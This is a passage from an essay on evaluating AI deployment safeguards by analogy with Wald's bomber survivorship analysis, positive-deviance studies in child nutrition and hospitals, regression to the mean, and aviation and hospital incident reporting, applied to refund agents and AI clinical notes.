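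For a retailer that wants to know how its own new deployment will fare, the number of trials is closer to 49, the number of deployments, than to the number of refunds they handled. If each deployment handled 10,000 refunds without harm, counting all 490,000 as trials would put the upper bound on harm at about six in a million per refund. But *R-BED*'s figures apply only if the trials are independent and come from real operating conditions. Refunds within one company are not independent, since they share a model, a set of approvers and often the same fraudsters.

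*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked, in how many patients and for how long, whenever they claim to have found zero harm. The formula can account for thoroughness. If an organisation notices only half of the harm its agent does, the bound doubles, from 6% to 12% for 49 cases. A press release about a project in its fourth month, from a company without a fraud audit, would hardly support any bound.

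The bound isn't an estimate either. Some drug side effects never appear in trials and are discovered only when doctors report them after the drug is on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulatory guidance tells companies to derive a frequency for such effects from the rule of three and not to use the rate of spontaneous reports. The article warns that this can make a side effect nobody saw in the trials appear more common than it is. Likewise, 49 clean cases leave open the possibility that 6% of AI deployments do harm, but they aren't evidence that 6% do.

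Learning about a safeguard from such bounds requires a second group without it. *R-BED* recommends running otherwise identical tests with a control on and off, then comparing the highest plausible harm rate with the control to the lowest plausible rate without it. If the 10,000 deployments above had been such a test, the highest plausible rate with S would be about 0.21%, based on five failures, and the lowest without S would be 0.78%, based on 50. Even on this cautious reading, S would remove nearly three-quarters of the harm. A showcase in which every case uses S doesn't allow this comparison, because it provides no harm rate without S.

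### The planes that came back

During the Second World War, Abraham Wald, a mathematician in a research group at Columbia University, worked out how to learn from survivors. In the popular story, the American military wants to add armour where returning bombers have the most bullet holes. Wald tells the officers to armour the engines instead, because planes hit there do not come back.

In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman finds very little evidence for the best parts of this story. Wald's memoranda are technical and contain no advice about armour. But W. Allen Wallis, who headed the research group, later wrote that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits, and that Wald saw why this was a mistake. Wald's method is more useful here than the anecdote. Marc Mangel and Francisco Samaniego explained it in their 1984 article *Abraham Wald's Work on Aircraft Survivability*,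 and Casselman works through the example they took from Wald.

Of 400 planes on a mission, 380 return. Of these, 320 have no hits, 32 have one, 20 have two, four have three, two have four and two have five. Nobody can examine the 20 missing planes. Wald assumes that enemy fire brought them all down and that no plane received more than five hits. As a first approximation, he also assumes that a plane has the same probability q of surviving each hit, however many it has already taken.

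A plane hit twice then returns with probability q², so if 20 planes came back with two hits, about 20/q² must have taken two hits in all. The same reasoning works for every other number of hits. Since 320 planes escaped untouched, the enemy must have hit the other 80, which gives:

32/q + 20/q² + 4/q³ + 2/q⁴ + 2/q⁵ = 80

The solution is q ≈ 0.85, so each hit has about a 15% chance of bringing a plane down. The 80 on the right is the sum of the 60 damaged planes that returned and the 20 planes that did not. If Wald had known only about the returning planes, he would have had to use 60 and would have found q = 1, meaning that hits never bring a plane down. If the same planes had returned from a mission that lost 100, he would have found that each hit has a 39% chance of bringing a plane down. The estimate changes with the number of planes lost, even though the returning planes are identical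 in all three cases.

Working out which parts of a plane are vulnerable also requires knowing where hits fall on planes in general. Wald's *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (1980), the published form of his memoranda, gives the example of a plane with two areas, where all the hits on returning planes are in one of them. Perhaps the enemy never hit the other area, or perhaps every hit there was fatal. The damage on returning planes is consistent with both. Wald suggested working out where hits fall from how the guns scatter their fire, or by firing dummy bullets and recording where they land.

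In Wald's hypothetical example, the chance of a hit on each part of the plane is proportional to its area. The engines make up 26.9% of the surface but have only 19.3% of the hits on returning planes, while the fuselage makes up 34.6% of the surface and has 38.6% of the hits. Wald divides each part's share of the observed hits by its share of the area, then multiplies by the overall survival rate, which is again 0.85. This gives a 61% chance of surviving a hit to the engines and a 95% chance of surviving a hit to the fuselage.

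This is close to the comparison a reader of a showcase would like to make. The engines' area corresponds to a safeguard's adoption rate, and their share of hits on returning planes corresponds to the safeguard's share among successes. But Wald's data covered every plane that returned, not a self-selected group, so he had no publication ratio to account for. His planes were also lost often. In the mission of 400, a quarter of the planes that were hit never returned, so the survivors differed visibly from the full set of planes hit. If only 1% had been lost, the two groups would have looked almost the same.

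Where Wald could not defend an exact value, he calculated a range. In one example, he assumed only that each hit reduces a plane's chance of surviving the next one to between 80% and 90% of what it was. The chance of surviving a first hit then lies between 84% and 97%, and the chance of surviving five hits between 9% and 15%. Fe (2022), in *Gone with the Planes*, sees this as an early form of partial identification, economists' term for reporting every answer that the data and the stated assumptions allow. Analysts later used Wald's method on data from the Korean and Vietnam wars.

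The retailer can try the same with a showcase in which nine in ten successes have an approval limit. Suppose its managers are confident that 70% to 90% of all retailers with refund agents have a limit, and that the organisers are one to three times as likely to publish a success with a limit as one without. The success ratio could then be anything from 0.33 to 3.9, so the managers can't tell whether retailers with a limit succeed more or less often. If a survey found that 80% of these retailers have a limit, and the organisers could show that they were equally likely to publish either kind of success, the ratio would be 2.25.

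## How does positive deviance learn from success, and could it work for AI?

Investigators who use positive deviance start by measuring a whole group, so they know how unusual a success is and can check whether less successful members do the same things. Public health workers developed the method to improve child nutrition, and researchers later applied it in hospitals.

### Well-nourished children in poor families

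*The Positive Deviance Approach* (Baxter and Lawton, 2022) traces the term to the 1960s. It quotes an early paper that proposed looking in undernourished communities for families with a child in the top quarter for height and weight, and studying how those families obtained, stored and prepared food. Their practices might be unusual, but since local families already followed them, they were probably affordable and acceptable to the neighbours.

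The best-known application of positive deviance is Jerry and Monique Sternin's work for the charity Save the Children in Vietnam. They and David Marsh describe part of it in *Hearth Nutrition Model* (1997), edited by Wollinka, Keeley and colleagues. In four rural communes with about 26,000 inhabitants, volunteers weighed the children under three and compared each weight with an international standard for the child's age. This gave each child a Z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the standard's median. The programme counted −2 or higher as normal and below −3 as severe malnutrition. Of 1,893 children, 42% had a normal weight and 23% were severely malnourished.

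A positive deviant was a very poor family with a normally nourished child. Local teams identified poor families from a public ranking of households by rice production. Each team visited four positive deviants and two wealthy families with a severely malnourished child. The poor families fed their children tiny shellfish and greens from the rice paddies. Anyone could gather these foods for free, but most parents did not consider them suitable for small children. Hygiene also differed. The programme then ran sessions in which mothers of severely malnourished children cooked and fed them an extra meal on 12 days over two weeks. Each mother had to bring a handful of the paddy foods to attend.

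Two years later, 6% of the children under three were severely malnourished, and the average Z-score of the original group had risen by 0.36. The children who had started out severely malnourished gained 1.44 on average, while those who had started out normal lost 0.44. Some of that pattern would appear without any programme, because a child weighed during a bout of diarrhoea will probably weigh more next time, and a child weighed at an unusually good moment will probably score lower. But such fluctuations would not raise the whole group's average. A separate survey by Vietnam's National Institute of Nutrition also found 68% less severe malnutrition in the programme's area than in a similar area nearby.

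It is harder to tell how much the shellfish helped, because the programme also dewormed children, supplied eggs or tofu, and lent laying hens to families whose children failed to recover. Two evaluators of a related programme in Haiti doubted that its positive deviance studies had discovered anything, because they found the same diet in every community and the staff already knew it. The evaluators thought the method was valuable because it persuaded mothers, who could see that a neighbour as poor as them was feeding her child well.

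### The randomised trial

Save the Children later tested the approach more strictly. *An integrated child nutrition intervention improved growth of younger, more malnourished children* (2002) reports that researchers randomly chose six Vietnamese communes to receive the programme and matched them with six that did not. They followed 238 children aged 5 to 25 months, half in each group, for a year.

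Overall, the children in the programme did not grow significantly better than the others. Those who were malnourished and no older than 15 months at the start did benefit. Their weight-for-age score fell by an average of 0.05 in the first four months, compared with 0.25 for similar children outside the programme. According to the trial report, the overall result may have been weak because fewer children than expected were malnourished at the start, or because the comparison children had also received deworming treatment.

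A benefit in one subgroup is weaker evidence than a benefit overall, because researchers who examine enough subgroups will find a difference in one of them by chance. This one is at least plausible, since very young, malnourished children had the most to gain. Yet *The power of positive deviance* (Marsh, Schroeder and colleagues, 2004), which the Sternins co-wrote, says of the same trial that the intervention children "grew better", without mentioning that the overall difference was not significant. It also reports that children in the programme ate more and had fewer respiratory infections, so the programme may have changed behaviour more than it changed growth.

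Evidence from elsewhere varies in quality. *Effectiveness of Positive Deviance Approach to Reduce Malnutrition among under Five Children* reviews interventions in several countries and reaches a favourable conclusion. It cites a Cambodian programme in which the share of underweight children fell by 12.8% compared with a control group. But *Evaluation of mobile phone based Positive Deviance Hearth child undernutrition program* cites an earlier review's criticism that many studies had small samples, no randomisation and no control group.

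### Four stages in American hospitals

Elizabeth Bradley and other health researchers adapted the method for hospitals and divided it into four stages. Their example is the treatment of heart attacks in which a blocked artery must be reopened at once. The time from a patient's arrival to the reopening of the artery is called door-to-balloon time, and a national guideline set a limit of 90 minutes for American hospitals. In 2004–05, fewer than half of patients were treated that fast, and the figure had barely changed for years.

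The first stage is to find the outliers in data that cover a whole population. The researchers used a national registry of heart attack patients to pick out about 35 hospitals whose median time over their last 50 cases was 90 minutes or less. They ranked these by improvement over four years and chose 11 of the most improved. The registry also contained the slow hospitals, so the team knew how exceptional its 11 were. The World Economic Forum can't know how exceptional its MINDS winners are, because it has data only on organisations that applied.

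In the second stage, investigators study the outliers closely to form hypotheses. Bradley's team toured the 11 hospitals and interviewed 122 people, including cardiologists, nurses, ambulance crews and managers. The team listed specific practices and also recorded impressions that were harder to measure, such as the support of senior managers. A well-made showcase can be as good as this, but it usually publishes such a list as its lessons, while Bradley's team treated the list as a set of guesses.

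The third stage tests the guesses on a larger sample that includes ordinary and poor performers. The researchers surveyed 365 hospitals about their practices and compared the answers with each hospital's times. If fast and slow hospitals had used a practice equally often, it would have shown no association and dropped out, however prominent it had been during the visits. Baxter and Lawton list six practices that survived:

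- emergency doctors call in the treatment team themselves, without waiting for a cardiologist (about 8 minutes faster);
- a single phone call summons the whole team (14 minutes);
- the hospital summons the team while the patient is still in the ambulance (15 minutes);
- staff get prompt feedback on their times (9 minutes);
- the hospital expects the team to arrive within 20 minutes of being paged;
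- a senior cardiologist is always on site.

These are still associations. A hospital that arranges a single phone call may be better organised in many other ways, and the statistical model can adjust only for what the survey asked. But showcases do not include even this kind of test, and their own cases could not support it because they include no poor performers for comparison.

The last stage is to spread the practices that survived the earlier stages. The American College of Cardiology (ACC) ran a campaign backed by 38 organisations, and about 1,000 of the 1,400 hospitals that perform the procedure joined. By 2008, about three-quarters of patients received treatment within 90 minutes. Medicare, the public insurer, may deserve some of the credit, because it was starting to publish hospitals' performance and attach modest payments to it.

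### Faster treatment and unchanged mortality

Hospitals sped up heart attack treatment to save lives, but the death rate among their patients barely changed. The ACC's *NCDR Study Shows D2B Times for STEMI Have Improved* (2013) summarises an analysis of 96,738 patients at 515 hospitals. Between 2005–06 and 2008–09, the median time from arrival to treatment fell from 83 to 67 minutes, and the share of patients treated within 90 minutes rose from 60% to 83%. The share who died in hospital went from 4.8% to 4.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The analysts pointed out that much of the delay occurs before patients reach the hospital, so further reducing the delay inside it may add little.

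Nallamothu, Normand, Bradley and colleagues (2015) offered a different explanation in *Relation between door-to-balloon times and mortality after primary percutaneous coronary intervention*. They examined about 150,000 procedures from 2005 to 2011 and found that, for individual patients, each ten-minute reduction in door-to-balloon time was associated with 8% lower odds of dying in hospital. Over the same years, the number of patients receiving the procedure at these hospitals grew by 55%. They argue that the new patients were at higher risk, which could hide a benefit to each patient in the national average.

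That argument is reasonable but inconclusive, because patients who take longer to treat may be sicker in ways the registry doesn't record. If so, the association exaggerates the benefit of faster treatment. The hospitals clearly learned to work faster, but how many lives this saved is uncertain.

The choice of measure is therefore critical. The search started from hospitals with short times, so it could only find practices associated with short times. Someone who studied the refund agents with the fastest payouts would learn how to pay refunds quickly, including fraudulent ones.

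### What reviews of the method found

Few studies have gone as far as the heart attack project. *What methods are used to apply positive deviance within healthcare organisations?* (Baxter, Taylor and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 37 articles on 22 projects. Most of the articles identified high performers and formed hypotheses about them, but few tested the hypotheses or spread the results. Comparison groups were rare. The articles' quality scores ranged from 2% to 50% of the maximum.

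The reviewers call the evidence on effectiveness limited, but they say this as background to their study, not as one of its results. They judged the projects too varied to combine into an estimate of how well the method works. In their introduction, they write that better adherence to the guideline increased survival in the heart attack project, which is a stronger claim than the registry data support. In a larger 2024 review of 125 articles, Kassie and colleagues found similar faults, including unclear criteria for choosing positive deviants and missing comparisons.

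Some projects chose their positive deviants from the winners of national awards, a method that Baxter and colleagues say appears to lack validity or reliability. This reintroduces selection on success, so the project loses its main advantage over a showcase.

Baxter and Lawton describe a better example, a Brazilian trial in which nurse managers in one hospital unit identified colleagues who were especially good at cleaning their hands. Staff then met twice a month to discuss what worked, while a comparable unit carried on as before. Electronic counters recorded nearly twice as many hand cleanings in the first unit, and it had fewer infections. The managers picked the role models from personal knowledge, so these may not have been the best performers, but the trial only needed to measure whether the meetings changed anything. Two units are limited evidence for a general conclusion, though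 the second unit later adopted the approach, and both kept up their gains for another year.

### The best of a hundred

Even with data on everyone, the top performer may have been lucky. If 100 AI deployments each handle 200 cases with the same true error rate of 5%, they will make ten errors on average, but the counts will vary by chance. The best will typically make about three errors (1.5%) and the worst about 18 (9%).

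An investigator who visits the best deployment will find something to admire, perhaps a morning meeting where staff discuss the previous day's doubtful cases. But the expected number of errors in its next 200 cases is ten, the same as for every other deployment. This is called regression to the mean. When someone selects a group for its extreme results, its next results will on average be closer to the middle, because the extreme results were partly luck.

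The worst deployment leads to the opposite mistake. After a quarter with 18 errors, its managers will probably add a safeguard. Errors will then fall to about ten, and they will believe the safeguard nearly halved the number. Some published accounts of safeguards introduced after a bad spell probably contain this mistake.

Repeated measurement removes much of the luck. A deployment with no real advantage has a one in ten chance of finishing among the best ten in any period, and a one in 1,000 chance of doing so in three periods in a row. Among 100 equal deployments, there is about a 10% chance that any of them does so. If four do, they probably differ from the rest in some way. Baxter and Lawton likewise prefer sustained performance to a one-off success. They also recommend statistical process control, a set of charting methods that separate ordinary variation from variation with a particular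 cause. With the usual limits of three standard deviations, a chart of the 100 deployments would flag only rates below about 0.4% or above 9.6%, so it would not flag the apparent success at 1.5% or the apparent failure at 9%.

Investigators can also shrink each observed rate towards the average, by an amount that depends on how much of the variation is due to chance:

estimated rate = average + w × (observed rate − average)

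Here w is the variance of the true rates divided by the sum of that variance and the variance due to chance. If all deployments are equally good, w is zero and the best estimate for each is the average. Suppose the observed rates have a standard deviation of 1.84 percentage points. With 200 cases per deployment, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 1.54 points, which leaves about 1 point for real differences (1.84² − 1.54² ≈ 1²). Then w is about 0.3, and a deployment with an observed rate of 1.5% has an estimated true rate of about 4%. It is probably better than average, but not nearly as good as it looks. With 2,000 cases per deployment and the same real differences, w would be about 0.8 and the estimate 2.2%.

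Neither technique helps an investigator interpret what they see on a visit. To do that, they need to visit average and poor performers too, preferably without knowing which are which. In their own study of hospital wards for older people, Baxter and Lawton's team compared four wards that had exceptionally good safety records with four that were only somewhat above average. They kept 14 characteristics that were absent from the comparison wards or substantially different there, such as a stable team whose members knew one another well. If they had visited only the best wards, their list would have been longer and included many things that every decent ward does. Including poor wards would have made the contrast even sharper.

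### Learning from ordinary work

Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher, proposed a different way of learning from success, called Safety-II. In the traditional approach, which he calls Safety-I, investigators wait for something to go wrong, find the cause and remove it. In Safety-II, they study how everyday work usually goes well. Baxter and Lawton explain that Safety-II assumes good and bad outcomes arise in the same way, from people constantly adjusting to conditions that no procedure fully anticipates. A Safety-II study therefore looks at "work as done" rather than "work as imagined" by whoever wrote the procedure.

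Baxter and Lawton see positive deviance as closer to Safety-I than its supporters might expect. Researchers using positive deviance look for the specific causes of unusually good results in order to spread them, much as accident investigators look for the causes of accidents in order to remove them. Safety-II focuses less on outliers.

A Safety-II researcher at the retailer with the refund agent might sit with the approvers on an ordinary day. The researcher might find that they have stopped following the written checklist, which takes 12 minutes per claim, and instead phone the customer whenever a photograph looks odd. These calls wouldn't appear in any incident report, because they happen on days when nothing goes wrong. If management later replaced the approvers' phones with a chat window, it could remove their most important safeguard without knowing it existed.

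Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, criticised this scheme in a 2020 paper, *Safety III*. She argued that Safety-I is a caricature, since engineers of aircraft and weapons have for decades analysed hazards before accidents happen and built controls against them into their designs. In her view, safety comes from controlling hazards throughout a system's design and operation, and people should learn from accidents, incidents and audits of how the system is performing.

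One reply is that Hollnagel never meant Safety-II to replace the older approach, since he and his co-authors had already presented the two as complementary in a 2015 white paper. His description of Safety-I also fits some fields better than others. Leveson's examples come from engineering, while Baxter and Lawton write that health care has traditionally relied on incident reports and investigations after the fact. Most organisations that deploy AI agents probably resemble a hospital more than an aircraft manufacturer, since they buy a system, write some rules and react when something goes wrong.

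Leveson's objection is stronger when the question is whether a particular practice prevents harm. If good and bad days involve the same adjustments, watching only good days can't show which adjustments are dangerous. The approvers' phone calls might catch forgeries, or they might mainly reassure the approvers, who then pay any customer who sounds friendly. Watching approvers is a good way to discover that they make these calls, but finding out whether the calls work would require a comparison or a test with planted forgeries.

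### Positive deviance with AI

None of the studies above concerns AI, so what follows is an untested proposal. The method needs a known population of deployments that face similar constraints, and an outcome that is frequent and worth improving. It also needs organisations to let investigators in, and competitors may refuse to do this.

AI-written clinical notes could meet these conditions. A health system might have 100 clinics that use the same AI tool to draft a note from each consultation, which the doctor then corrects and signs. The health system has a list of its clinics, so the population is known. Errors are probably common enough to count. Since one organisation runs all the clinics, it can ask each to take part and has little reason to keep the best clinic's methods secret.

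The share of signed notes that still contain an error that could affect treatment, such as a wrong dose or a missing allergy, is a better outcome measure than how often doctors correct the draft. The software can log corrections automatically, but few corrections may only mean that doctors sign without reading. To find the remaining errors, reviewers who don't know which clinic a note came from would compare a random sample of notes with recordings of the consultations. With 200 notes per clinic and ten minutes per note, this would take over 3,300 hours, close to two years of one person's work. A health system could reduce this work by reviewing fewer notes in a first round and concentrating later rounds on clinics that might be exceptional, though it would also have to keep reviewing some average clinics for comparison.

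Clinics also differ in their patients. Baxter and Lawton warn that some apparent high performers do well only because they have simpler cases or more money, and that different adjustments for this can change which ones rank highest. A sports clinic that treats sprained ankles will have cleaner notes than a clinic where patients take nine medicines and speak through an interpreter. The investigators should compare clinics within a specialty, and treat a clinic as a positive deviant only if it stays near the top under several reasonable adjustments.

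On their visits, they might find that doctors at the best clinics read every dose aloud during the consultation, which gives the tool a clear recording to work from. To test the hypothesis that this reduces errors, the health system could survey all 100 clinics, as Bradley's team did with hospitals, or go further and ask a random half of the clinics where doctors don't read doses aloud to start doing so. This is practical because errors are frequent. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 5% to 4%, at the usual significance level, the reviewers would need about 6,700 notes in each group, or somewhat more because notes from one clinic tend to resemble each other.

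Reversed actions are another candidate. When an AI agent cancels the wrong order or changes the wrong file, someone often undoes the mistake, and the system's log records both steps. An e-commerce platform where thousands of shops use the same agent could easily calculate each shop's reversal rate. Model providers and platforms are better placed to do this than individual companies because they already have data on all their customers.

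However, people reverse only the mistakes they notice. Suppose two shops each let the agent take 10,000 actions. In the first, 100 actions are wrong and staff reverse 80. In the second, 300 are wrong and staff reverse 30. The reversal rate is 0.8% in the first shop and 0.3% in the second, so an investigator who trusted the log would study the second. Yet that shop makes three times as many mistakes and overlooks nine in ten of them. Auditors could quickly discover this by checking 500 randomly chosen unreversed actions from each shop. They should find about one mistake in the first shop and about 14 in the second.

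A shop can also achieve a low error rate by giving the agent only easy refunds. If staff handle every difficult one, the agent's record will be excellent, but the staff may be making the mistakes instead. The platform should therefore count errors across all refunds, whoever decides them. A safeguard that sends hard cases to people who decide them well would then get credit for doing so.

AI systems also change quickly, which makes repeated measurement difficult. Three annual rounds of measurement would cover several versions of the underlying model, and a clinic could lose its advantage because the tool no longer makes the errors its doctors had learned to catch. Monthly rounds are feasible where a deployment handles thousands of cases a month, but a company whose agent drafts 30 contracts a year has too few to take part usefully. If Marsh and colleagues are right that useful examples usually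 make up 1% to 10% of a population, investigators need at least dozens of deployments to have a good chance of finding a few.

Positive deviance fails at its first stage, identifying the best performers, when the harm is rare and severe, because nearly every deployment finishes the year without an incident. By the rule of three, a single deployment would need about 300 years without an incident to rule out an annual rate of 1%.

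Investigators could look for positive deviants on something that can be measured more often than disasters and might predict them, such as the share of planted forgeries that approvers catch, or how quickly staff can stop an agent that starts deleting files. Those skills are worth having, and some organisations are surely much better at them than others. But someone would still have to show that the skills prevent disasters. The heart attack campaign had trouble with the equivalent step even though deaths were common, at about one patient in 20.

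## How do aviation and medicine learn from reported failures?

When serious harm is too rare to separate good performers from lucky ones, the few cases that go wrong are worth studying closely. In aviation, independent investigators examine accidents, and a separate confidential system collects reports of less serious events from the people involved. Hospitals adopted reporting on a large scale but built much less capacity to investigate.

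### From a crash to a new maintenance manual

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has investigated civil aviation accidents since 1967. It is independent of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, so it can criticise the regulator. The NTSB cannot make rules or punish anyone, and nobody may use its conclusions about the cause of an accident as evidence in court.

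Investigators need help from the companies that built and flew the aircraft, but those companies have a stake in the result. Under the compromise described in NTSB's *The Party System*, companies may send technical experts but no lawyers, and they check the factual reports for accuracy. They take no part in the analysis or in writing the final report, though they can propose findings, which go on the public record. An investigation usually takes 12 to 24 months, according to NTSB's *The Investigative Process*.

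In September 2022, a DHC-3 Otter seaplane dived into Mutiny Bay in Washington State, killing all ten people on board. According to the NTSB's *Flight Control System Failure Leads to Fatal Floatplane Crash* (2023), the US Navy helped raise about 85% of the aircraft from roughly 200 feet of water. Within days of starting to examine the wreckage, investigators found that the actuator controlling the plane's pitch had separated into two parts. A nut had unscrewed in flight because a small lock ring was missing, and the design had no second lock.

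Seven weeks after the crash, the NTSB urged regulators to have every Otter inspected. The FAA made inspections mandatory a week later. The Spokesman-Review reported that one operator, Kenmore, then designed a second lock and fitted it to its ten Otters. Other changes took longer. The manufacturer rewrote its maintenance manual to require mechanics to fit a new lock ring whenever they take the actuator apart, and to check that the nut is tight and properly seated. It also warned operators about unapproved seals that made the part harder to assemble correctly. NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* records that the board closed the three recommendations behind these changes in April 2026, more than three and a half years after the crash.

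Otter aircraft lose pitch control too rarely for statistics to show whether a second lock helps. Investigators could instead trace the physical sequence and see where a second lock would have interrupted it. This reasoning is convincing for a nut but weaker for a safeguard that depends on people, such as the retailer's approval rule, because an approver who sees a forged photograph may still approve the refund.

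The NTSB tracks each recommendation until the board closes it. U.S. law requires the Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes the FAA, to respond to recommendations in writing within 90 days, but the Secretary can decline to adopt them. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* found that nearly a quarter of the NTSB's recommendations to the FAA since 2000 had either ended in action the board judged unacceptable or been replaced by a new recommendation after another crash.

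### Reports from the people involved

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. NASA (2021) reports that six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood air traffic control in the same way as the TWA crew and narrowly missed the same mountain. The United crew told their company, which had no way to warn other airlines.

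The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975 and promised not to use reports against the people who sent them, but pilots were wary because the FAA could also suspend their licences. According to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, this distrust is why the FAA asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to receive the reports instead. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since 1976, with FAA funding. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others sent it 106,087 reports in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*.

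If someone breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the FAA may still find a violation but will not impose a fine or suspend a licence. This protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent, did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and was the person's first in five years. FAA's *Business Rules* adds that NASA passes reports of crimes to the authorities and reports of accidents to the NTSB.

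Two analysts screen each report within five working days and may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then removes all identifying details, returns the strip bearing the reporter's name as proof of filing, and destroys the original report. This prevents anyone from tracing the reporter, but also from checking the story later.

When a report describes a fixable hazard, NASA alerts whoever has the authority to fix it. In 2023, it sent a notice about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that the markings met the standards but could be hard to see in bad weather, and that it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway. In another case, a chart for pilots and a chart for controllers showed different directions for the same holding pattern, and the FAA arranged a correction.

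Such alerts are rare. Between 2014 and 2023, NASA received about 928,000 reports and issued about 1,560 alerts, or about one for every 600 reports. It also publishes a monthly newsletter of lessons and shares a selection of reports with researchers, but it cannot order repairs.

### Why the reports cannot measure risk

NASA's *Altitude Deviations* (2008), a collection of 50 sample reports, warns that reports on a topic cannot show how common the problem is. NASA receives several thousand reports a year of aircraft leaving their assigned altitude, but these could be more than half of all such events or a small fraction of them. One area may also appear to have more near collisions than another only because its pilots are more willing to report them.

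As with AI incidents, a raw count combines exposure, risk and people's readiness to report:

reports = exposure × events per unit of exposure × probability that someone reports an event

The number of reports to ASRS can change even if the safety of each flight does not. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic, and an advertising campaign for the system could raise the count.

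The offer of immunity probably also distorts the mix of reports, because it gives pilots a personal reason to report their own mistakes, such as flying too high, but not hazards such as a faded sign. The FAA acknowledges this motive but believes it is becoming less common. It advises against using the reports to study distributions or trends. NASA treats the number of reports as a minimum, so 881 reports of a problem would mean it happened at least 881 times. This assumes the reports are accurate, and NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that the agency does not verify them.

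From 2001 to 2004, NASA tried to measure incident rates directly. It surveyed more than 29,000 pilots about how many incidents they had seen and how much they had flown, which would have supplied the missing exposure data. But *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (Wood, 2009) reports that the National Research Council found flaws in the survey's design and concluded that nobody should use the data to measure rates or trends.

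### The helicopter route in Washington

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. According to KVIA, the ASRS database contained reports of 23 near collisions between passenger planes and helicopters at that airport since 1988, and only ten were from the previous 12 years.

Homendy (2026), the NTSB's chairwoman, testified to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that flight-tracking data showed planes and helicopters on two of the local routes coming within 500 feet of each other 348 times between January 2018 and February 2025, and within 1,000 feet 4,067 times. The reports and the tracking data do not count quite the same thing, since some of these encounters may not have alarmed anyone, and fewer than a fifth of ASRS reports enter the database. Still, anyone who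 judged the danger by the reports would have badly underestimated how often aircraft came close.

The reports were also useful for showing what an encounter was like and how the crew escaped. In April 2024, for example, an airline pilot described a collision warning, a helicopter about 300 feet below, and the crew's evasive action. The tracking data show how often encounters happened and where they clustered.

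NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) concludes that the FAA had data on repeated close encounters but did not analyse them sufficiently or act on them. Local controllers had also raised concerns, but these did not lead to a change in time either. FAA rules required a yearly review of helicopter routes, yet the agency could not document any such review for the Washington area. A helicopter flying at the route's maximum altitude along the river's eastern shore would have passed about 75 feet below an airliner landing on the runway involved.

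After the crash, the FAA immediately restricted the airspace. On 11 March, the NTSB issued an urgent recommendation to close that stretch of the route whenever planes were using the runway, and the FAA removed the stretch from its charts three days later. The remedy was simple, and information that could have prompted it had been available for years.

Controllers relied on helicopter pilots to see airliners and keep clear of them. This had worked day after day, which made the arrangement look safer than it was. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) call this reasoning "false assurance from prior success" and describe it in the years before the *Challenger* disaster, when each shuttle flight that survived damaged seals made the next launch easier to approve.

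### Hospitals collected the reports

Many hospitals introduced incident reporting after the US Institute of Medicine drew attention to deaths from medical error in its 1999 report *To Err Is Human*. Hospitals have an advantage over airlines for studying under-reporting because they keep notes on every patient. Researchers can search these notes for harm and check how much of it staff reported.

In *Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents in an NHS hospital*, Sari, Sheldon and colleagues (2007) compared staff reports with patients' notes for 1,006 admissions to an English hospital. Reviewers found 303 incidents in the notes, of which staff had reported 33, or 11%. Staff had also reported 21 incidents that the reviewers missed, so the notes were incomplete too. The reporting system missed an even larger share of the most important cases, picking up six of the 110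 admissions in which an incident harmed the patient.

Two American studies also found that most harm went unreported. Classen and colleagues (2011) used several methods to find 393 cases of patient harm in three hospitals. Voluntary reports had captured four of them, or about 1%. In 2012, the inspector general of the US health department estimated that hospital reporting systems captured 14% of the harm to Medicare patients. The percentages differ partly because the studies used different definitions of harm and covered different hospitals.

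The inspector general also tracked what happened after 293 cases of harm. Staff reported 40, hospitals investigated 28, and only five of those investigations led to a change in policy or practice. Most of the cases went unreported, often because staff did not think of the event as something to report.

Carl Macrae, who studied incident reporting in airlines before turning to health care, argued in *The problem with incident reporting* (2016) that hospitals had copied the wrong part of aviation's system. Airlines use reports to find problems that deserve a proper investigation. Health services urged staff to report as much as possible and often treated the number of reports as an achievement, but had too few people to investigate them. Patient safety experts interviewed by Mitchell, Schuster and colleagues (2016) had similar complaints about poor processing of reports and too little visible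 action afterwards.

The inspector general's figures only partly support this criticism, since hospitals did investigate most of the cases that staff reported. But a hospital's own investigation may be brief, and the investigators may work for the managers whose decisions they are examining. ASRS receives over 100,000 reports a year and acts directly on very few, but experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics read every one and choose which to pass on, so a high volume of reports is not the whole problem. In 2017, England created a national body for independent health care investigations, partly modeled on its air accident investigators.

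### Conditions for useful reports

The retailer with the refund agent could copy much of this on a small scale. An approver who has paid a forged claim by honest mistake needs to be able to admit it without losing a bonus. Approvers may not trust a promise of this from their own manager, who has the power to punish them, just as pilots distrusted the FAA's promise. The reports could go to someone outside the refund team who removes the names.

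The investigator should have no stake in the findings. A manager who chose the AI agent will be tempted to blame the approver, and the company that sold it to blame the retailer's settings. Both have information the investigator needs, so they should supply and check facts, as manufacturers do for the NTSB, but leave the conclusions to the investigator.

The retailer can measure its exposure by counting refunds in the payment system, which records every one whether or not anyone reports a problem. Three reports of forged photographs of televisions alert the retailer to how fraudsters work, but it would still have to audit a random sample of paid claims to find out how often they succeed.

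Finally, a named person should have to answer each recommendation by a fixed date, and someone else should check whether the promised change happened. Requiring only a written reply is weak, as the FAA's record shows, but it at least makes a refusal visible.

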